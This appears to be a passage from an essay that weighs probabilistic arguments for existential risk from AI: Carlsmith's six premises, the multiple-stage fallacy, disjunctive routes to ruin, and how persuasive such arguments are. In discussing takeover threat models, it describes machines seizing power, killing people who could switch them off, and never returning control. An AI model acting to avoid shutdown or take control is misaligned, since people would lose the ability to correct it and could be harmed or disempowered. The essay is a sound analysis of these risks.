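Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk of extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. But step 5 also covers disempowerment. In the outcome Clark describes, people keep their formal authority over the machines and may live well, but the machines arrange things so that nobody ever uses it. Thorstad reports that Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many cases could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

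The conclusion that humans would die out also requires the premise that the machines in control would do something that left no humans alive, and would not care enough about any of us to avoid it.

Bostrom, quoted by Gallow, gave two reasons why machines with different goals might kill people. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi could have reason to remove possible threats and acquire unlimited resources. Humans might be threats, and they certainly consist of usable matter. People are most threatening while they can still switch the machines off or build rivals to them, so killing might be part of a takeover. Once people had permanently lost control, they would pose little threat and most of that reason for killing them would be gone, though the machines could still have reason to use their matter.

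The machines' need for resources would grow with their projects. Human bodies would supply little material, since all of them together weigh less than a ten-trillionth of what the Earth weighs. The land, water and sunlight that we live on would be much more useful. A machine whose goal was to compute ever more digits of pi would eventually have a use for them, while one whose goal was to cure a single disease would not. The premise that differing goals would lead to human extinction therefore requires either goals without a natural limit or projects that make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

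The machines would also have to lack any strong reason to keep us. As long as they needed people to run power stations and make chips, killing everyone would destroy them too. Once they no longer needed us, a little concern for us might be enough for them to let us live. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us the Earth's share. Machines with no concern for us at all would take that share too. Slight concern might therefore prevent extinction but not disempowerment, since the machines could let us live and still never give back control.

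## Whether a short chain of steps can carry the conclusion

Nobody can be sure of all five steps, so the strength of the short argument depends on the chance that all of them are true. That chance is the product of the chances of each step, assuming that the earlier steps are true. If a person gives each step a 90 per cent chance, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent.

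| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 98% | 90% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 25% | 0.1% |

Both extreme verdicts on AI risk therefore require strong opinions about the steps. Someone who relies on this argument alone and thinks disaster is 90 per cent likely must be about 98 per cent sure of every step. Someone who puts the chance that all five steps are true below one in a thousand must find every step improbable, or be almost certain that a particular step is false. Moderate probabilities of 40 to 70 per cent for each step give a combined probability of 1 to 17 per cent.

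If each of the four steps in *The Basic Case For Doom* has even odds, the chance that all four hold is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. The author's figures of 50, 60, 30 and 70 per cent also give about 6 per cent. But the 50 per cent is for superintelligence within ten years, while the post's conclusion is about the next few decades, so the total for the longer period should be higher. One reader put the chance of a transformative superintelligence in the next decade below 10 per cent. With the author's other three figures unchanged, that would bring the total below 1.3 per cent. One disagreement about timing can therefore change the total more than several disagreements about machines' goals.

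The steps need rewording before anyone multiplies their probabilities. Step 4 is only about what people can do reliably, so we have to replace it with the claim that some powerful machines actually end up with goals that leave out our survival. We also need a further factor to get the probability of extinction, because step 5 covers disempowerment too. If someone who got 59 per cent by multiplying the steps thought that half of all takeovers would leave people alive, she would put extinction at about 30 per cent.

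### Carlsmith's six figures

In 2021, Carlsmith gave the best-known set of numbers. The labels in this table are Thorstad's, and each entry in the last column is the product of the figures up to and including that row.

| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 21% |
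| Power-Seeking | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises, at 40 per cent each, reduce the total most. Carlsmith expected that a fully aligned system would be very hard to build, but the third premise is that it would be much harder to build than a dangerous system that still looks attractive to deploy. He thought that ordinary testing would expose many of these dangerous systems, and that regulation and liability would make companies wary of doubtful ones. The fourth premise requires misaligned systems to do more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The fifth requires this to grow into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and he didn't think that was inevitable even after damage on that scale.

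He had very little confidence in the total. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He was also generally suspicious of forecasts this specific, and noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

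When he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, he didn't give new figures for the separate premises, but an increase of that size doesn't require a dramatic change in any of them. Raising both of the 40 per cent figures to 57 per cent would double the total.

Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak confirmation, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps. A better check would be to give each version to different people who had seen neither.

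### Why each figure assumes the earlier steps

The rule for three claims is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and it extends to any number of claims. If there is an even chance of rain on Saturday, and an 80 per cent chance of rain on Sunday given a wet Saturday, the chance of a wet weekend is 40 per cent. A person who used the ordinary chance of rain on Sunday, say 50 per cent, would get 25 per cent and be wrong.

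The assumption is hard to keep in mind. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world in which companies have built strategic, power-seeking machines, released them anyway, and failed to stop them before they did a trillion dollars of damage. Regulators in that world have already failed at least once. A reader who pictures today's regulators instead will probably underestimate the chance that the damage would spread.

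The product is also only a lower bound on the conclusion's probability. In a valid argument such as Dung's, the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, but it can be true in other cases too. Carlsmith gave examples of such cases for his own argument, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or releasing one by accident. He thought these cases might add a percentage point or two, which implies roughly a 1 or 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if at least one premise is false. If someone put that chance at 20 per cent, most of her estimate of the risk would come from cases the argument doesn't cover.

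### When the steps share a cause

The rule is correct however the steps are related, but people often apply it as if the steps were independent. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance, or a safe one, where each has a 10 per cent chance. Within each world, the steps are independent. Each step then has an average chance of 50 per cent, and a careless forecaster would multiply the five averages and get 3 per cent.

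The right answer is the average of the probabilities that all five steps come true in each world. That probability is 59 per cent in the dangerous world and one in 100,000 in the safe world, so the average is about 30 per cent.

The conditional figures give the same result. The first step has an even chance of being true. If it turns out true, the odds that we are in the dangerous world rise to nine to one, so the second step has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Each further step that turns out true makes the dangerous world more likely.

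| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total | Total if every step stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 89% | 37% | 13% |
| 4 | 90% | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

The error is tenfold, though the forecaster was right about the average chance of every step.

How far the five steps resemble this case depends on facts about AI. Steps 4 and 5 probably do share a cause. If years of work fail to give machines decent goals, one likely reason is that people don't understand the machines well, which would also make the machines harder to predict and contain. Links between steps can also lower the joint chance. Visible failures at step 4 may frighten people into being careful, which would make step 5 less likely. If two steps each have a 50 per cent chance, but the second drops to 30 per cent once the first has happened, the joint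 chance is 15 per cent instead of 25. A forecaster therefore can't correct for links just by raising the estimate.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should not estimate probabilities this way at all. *Multiple stage fallacy* defines the fallacy as listing the stages leading to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. The alleged problem is that this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including events that then happen.

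His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump would have to survive six stages, from the early "free-for-all" to the "endgame", and Silver gave him at best an even chance at each. Six even chances multiply to 1.6 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

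In August, Silver may have been right that Trump was unlikely to win the nomination. His mistake was more probably in his estimates for the later stages, because a candidate who has won the early ones has shown he is much more popular than forecasters believed. All six stages depended largely on Trump's support among Republican voters, so the case is similar to the example of the dangerous and safe worlds. The five steps of the short argument are less alike, since they concern engineering, training and politics as well as the nature of minds. Silver's error is still a warning about them, but we can't assume that a similar error there would be as large.

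In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's criticism of estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages, and defends the method. Yudkowsky had three complaints. People estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier ones happened, or they try to assume it but don't change their minds enough. They forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can lower the final figure by adding stages. If someone never gives a stage more than 80 per cent, the result after ten stages is at most about 11 per cent.

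Kaufman had used the method to estimate his chance of revival through cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can restore them. He agreed that all three errors were possible but said he had guarded against them. Each of his figures assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded. He had also wanted a high answer, and had decided beforehand what chance would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that an early version included many vague "other" failures, with a combined chance of 75 per cent.

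He also pointed out that businesses use the method all the time. To predict how many visitors to its website will buy something, a shop estimates how many will reach each page on the way, and the result is usually better than a single guess. This is good evidence for the arithmetic but weaker evidence for using it on AI, because the shop can count thousands of visitors at every page, while nobody has data on civilisations that built superintelligent machines and where they went wrong.

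Carlsmith's estimate does fairly well against the three complaints. He made every figure conditional, allowed for other routes, and used figures as high as 95 per cent. He still granted that people may struggle to imagine the earlier premises coming true, and *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers for events such as an AI takeover. The complaint is plausible if people's figures are as middling as Yudkowsky thinks, but the remedy is to raise the figures that are too low.

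Yudkowsky's stronger claim that this is "a doomed methodology" goes too far. His colleague Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5 per cent much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Soares gave 85 per cent to the necessary systems being possible by 2070, 95 per cent to something like Alignment Difficulty, and 95 per cent to catastrophe if both were true. These figures multiply to about 77 per cent. People who are confident about the stages get high answers from the method, and Soares and Carlsmith disagree about machines and institutions.

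### Many routes to ruin

Soares also objects to the choice of which outcome to break into stages. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent. A disjunctive claim is true if any of several things is true. In his view, ruin is disjunctive because survival requires a chain of successes, and a failure at any point is enough for ruin. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that build AGI have to handle it safely, and someone has to find a way of using it that keeps others from destroying the world.

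With an even chance at each of these three, the chance of survival is one in eight, and the risk is 88 per cent. A person who tends to give each item a middling probability will therefore find disaster unlikely if she lists what must happen for it to occur, and likely if she lists what must happen to prevent it. Both lists can be correct, but the chance of disaster from the first and the chance of survival from the second must add up to 100 per cent. If they don't, she has misjudged something on at least one list.

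*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of an error that Soares's side could make, which is to treat related routes to disaster as independent. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a total chance of about 65 per cent. If all ten are versions of one route, and happen together or not at all, the total is still 10 per cent. A long list of routes to disaster is therefore no more persuasive than a long list of conditions that disaster requires, until someone shows how the items are related. One reader complained that Soares's post states many of his beliefs but describes few mechanisms or opposing considerations, which makes it hard to judge how his routes are related.

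Soares has a better case about the long run. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith's breakdown of the problem is about avoiding a catastrophe, when the aim should be to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The difference matters because a risk that persists accumulates. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent after fifty years and 63 per cent after a hundred. Carlsmith's estimate covers only the period to 2070, and he said that a later date would raise it.

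But the requirements for survival apply only if people build the dangerous machines. Someone who doubts step 2 can accept everything on Soares's list and still expect us to survive. Some of the requirements may also be alternatives to each other. If alignment turned out to be easy enough for careless companies to get right, nobody would need a special plan for stopping them.

### What a short chain can hide

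Carlsmith warned that using very few premises can also mislead readers. A single premise may combine several claims that all have to be true, and a reader who gives it one probability may not notice. He repeated the point when readers raised the multiple-stage fallacy in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

*The Basic Case For Doom*, for example, gives a 70 per cent probability to its last step, that an unaligned agentic AI will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. For this to happen, the AI must have a reason to do it, be able to do it, and not be stopped first. To be 70 per cent sure of all three, one has to be about 89 per cent sure of each. The author may well be that sure, but readers can't tell from the single figure.

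Long chains can also hide a weak step, because a reader who has agreed to twelve uncontroversial premises may not examine the thirteenth. Erhardt's sixteen lines have this fault, since the gap between competing for resources and being hostile to human values comes late, among lines that few people would dispute. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how much is hidden in an argument. It is more useful to split a step wherever someone could accept one half and reject the other, and to leave it whole otherwise.

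Many of the steps are also matters of degree. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* is a research group's summary of the same three claims that Grace outlined. It calls the argument suggestive but not watertight, and treats its success as a quantitative question that depends on how strongly machines pursue goals, how far those goals differ from ours, and how much more capable the machines are. If the wording of a step covers both weak and strong versions of a claim, readers can estimate the probability of the weak version when the conclusion needs the strong one, which makes the product of the probabilities too large.

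Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that powerful machines will pursue goals, made up of a 40 per cent chance that they will do so relentlessly and a 55 per cent chance that they will do so more mildly. Suppose also that relentless machines with bad goals would take control 80 per cent of the time, and milder ones 5 per cent. A reader who accepts the 95 per cent figure, but pictures only relentless machines when she estimates the chance of a takeover, gets 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent. The correct figure is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 35 per cent. This error makes the short argument look stronger, and it is easiest to make when the steps are brief.

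AI Impacts also assumes that nobody makes any further special effort to reduce the risk, because the summary is meant to help people decide whether to make that effort. Carlsmith's figures include his guesses about how people will respond. A high estimate that assumes no further effort may therefore be consistent with a low one that includes people's responses.

### How many sentences an argument needs

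Some people distrust the case for AI risk because it takes so long to explain. A writer on LessWrong said a strong argument must be simple enough to state in a sentence or two, since every extra detail is another chance to be wrong. He added that outside pure mathematics, arguments that chain several inferences rarely hold up, because the chance of a mistake grows with each one.

One commenter replied that the length of an argument depends largely on which premises the two sides already share. A specialist can say "instrumental convergence" to another specialist, but a newcomer needs several paragraphs. The commenter added that much of a long text clarifies the writer's claim or answers misunderstandings, rather than adding conditions that must hold for the conclusion to follow.

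Another participant agreed about communication but defended part of the original complaint. He thought every written argument has an ideal version that states all the necessary premises and nothing else. In his view, how likely the conclusion is depends on how many premises that version has and how likely each one is, so leaving some unsaid makes the argument shorter but no more likely to be true. When someone argued in two sentences that nobody knows how to give AI any particular values and so its values won't be friendly to us, he objected that this skipped nearly everything in dispute, including whether AIs will be driven by values at all.

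He was right about this, and his distinction removes most of the reason to demand brevity. A longer text can even make a conclusion more probable. Chalmers gave two arguments for human-level AI, one from copying brains and one from evolution, and either would be enough. If each had an even chance of being sound, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was sound would be 75 per cent. A critic who counted the second argument as an extra step would mistakenly lower the estimate instead of raising it.

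The author of the four-step essay from early 2026 thought that earlier introductions to AI risk were too complicated, and listed what was wrong with them:

- unnecessary details
- analogies that are too complex
- replies to objections that only insiders have heard of
- remarks about how the article differs from other articles
- a tone of science fiction
- jargon.

He admitted that his own essay still had too many details and sometimes answered objections its readers hadn't raised. Nearly everything on the list is a fault of presentation, so a writer can remove it without changing the premises. Cutting the replies to objections is riskier, since an objection that only insiders have heard of may still be correct.

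Duncan Sabien's *Deadly by Default* takes the opposite approach. It is a primer of about 8,000 words, with ten points and a conclusion, for someone who could follow a good high-school class. Sabien works at MIRI but wrote it on his own behalf. Most of the points end with the objection they are meant to answer. The second, for example, is that every improvement in AI makes money for whoever achieves it, which is his answer to people who say we will simply stop before we build anything dangerous.

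Several of the ten points support the same step in the argument, so it would be a mistake to treat them as ten separate links and multiply their probabilities. Doing so would give 35 per cent if each point were 90 per cent likely. The first two points, that developers are aiming at superintelligence and that every step towards it brings rewards, are both reasons to expect someone to build it. If the first were false, the second might be enough. Three others, about machines' access to information, their skill with people and their advantage over weaker opponents, all support the claim that we would lose a conflict. The chain is about as long as the short argument, and most of the 8,000 words support it.

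Sabien says in a postscript that, even at that length, he hasn't given the full, airtight argument for any of the ten points, and he asks readers not to reject a claim because they find a flaw in his summary. That is reasonable, since a good argument can be summarized badly, but it also means an undecided reader can't settle a point from the primer. His last point, that the much smarter side wins, rests largely on comparisons such as humans against beetles. But no beetles were watching for humans to gain their advantage, whereas machines would start out in our data centres, where we could watch for it.

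### Evidence instead of steps

Rob Bensinger gave a different reason for distrusting chains of steps in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He wrote that people expect ruin because of "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence" rather than a crisp deduction, and that the weight of each line varies from person to person.

This kind of update uses odds. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, or odds of one to nine. She learns three facts, each three times as likely if disaster is coming as if it is not. Each fact multiplies the odds by three, so they rise to 27 to nine, or three to one. The chance of disaster is now 75 per cent. No single fact proves much, and if she drops one of them, the odds are still even.

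One failure therefore weakens an argument from evidence less than it weakens a chain, but related items are a problem for both. If her three facts are really one fact that she heard from three people, she may multiply by three only once, and the chance is 25 per cent. Friends who read and discuss the same essays can easily count the same consideration several times. To avoid this, they can ask how surprising each new item would have been to someone who already knew the rest.

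Bensinger is probably right about how people reach their beliefs, but beliefs reached that way are hard for anyone else to check. If a critic refutes one line of evidence, the believer can say the others are enough. Bensinger also says that the considerations that moved a particular person can be hard to draw out. His five premises may not be why he believes the conclusion, but with them written out, a critic can see where to object, and a defender has to say what would follow if the objection succeeded.

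### Why nobody can write out the whole case

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, spent several months trying to decide what he thought about the risk, and concluded that some of the difficulty comes from the subject itself. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three "persuasion paradoxes":

1. The most direct way to show that AI could cause extinction is to describe a detailed and workable method. But publishing the method would itself create the danger.
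2. A really convincing argument would make people act to prevent the disaster, and so make its conclusion less likely to come true.
3. If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, then the route doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

The first paradox explains some of the vagueness that critics complain about. Nielsen heard an AI investor object that people who fear AI never describe convincingly how things would go wrong, and he thought the lack of such descriptions was something to be glad about. But secrecy justifies vagueness only about the means of killing people, not about why a machine would have bad goals or why developers wouldn't notice. Critics such as Thorstad and Grace mostly dispute those last two steps.

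The third paradox is less serious than it looks, because people can sometimes predict a result without predicting how it will happen. An amateur who plays Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without knowing any of the moves. But that confidence comes from Carlsen's record, and superintelligent machines have no record against humanity. People therefore have to reason from weaker comparisons, so it is unsurprising that they reach such different conclusions.

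Nielsen thinks the arguments on both sides are weak for reasons like these, so people choose a side based on temperament and their friends' beliefs. He contrasts this with physics, where the evidence forced people to accept that moving clocks run slow, however absurd it seemed. He also calls "probability of doom" a misleading idea because the outcome depends on choices. He had heard people at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically about choices that were partly theirs. But a probability can include a forecast of what people will choose, as Carlsmith's does. The harm comes when the people making those choices treat the forecast as something they can't affect.

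### Which short arguments persuade

Whether an argument persuades people is a separate question from whether it is sound, and is easier to test experimentally. Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote short summaries of arguments for AI risk, and people have tested how persuasive they are. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* reports that a summary about the danger of building machines that nobody understands was less effective than average, and that one comparing AI's relationship to humans with humans' relationship to orangutans was about average.

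The post's author blames the wording. The first summary packed too many new ideas into one sentence. The second was about whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The author found this needlessly abstract and proposed asking instead whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists. One reader preferred the orangutan question because it made him think about inventing something more powerful than himself. Another thought the whole comparison worthless as evidence because no ape designed us, an objection to the argument's soundness that better wording wouldn't answer.

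The author had not rigorously tested the rewritten versions. A drama teacher and trivia host who read the post guessed that about ten of the hundred people he regularly deals with would understand the examples if they gave them twenty seconds. Nobody tested that guess either. If he is right, a low score may show only that most people stopped reading.

Another reader suggested that campaigners avoid arguing that AI will seize power and argue instead that it will help dictators, which people readily believe. He expected the AI to depose the dictator, but thought the campaign could lead to the same policies. His plan might work, but support gained this way would reflect people's views of dictators and would not be evidence about whether machines will seize power.

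An experiment could measure how much the argument's persuasiveness depends on its logic. Researchers could randomly assign readers to Erhardt's original argument, a version with the missing premises filled in, or a version with a deliberate mistake, and ask them before and after reading how likely they think the conclusion is. If all three groups changed their minds by the same amount, something other than the steps would be persuading them.
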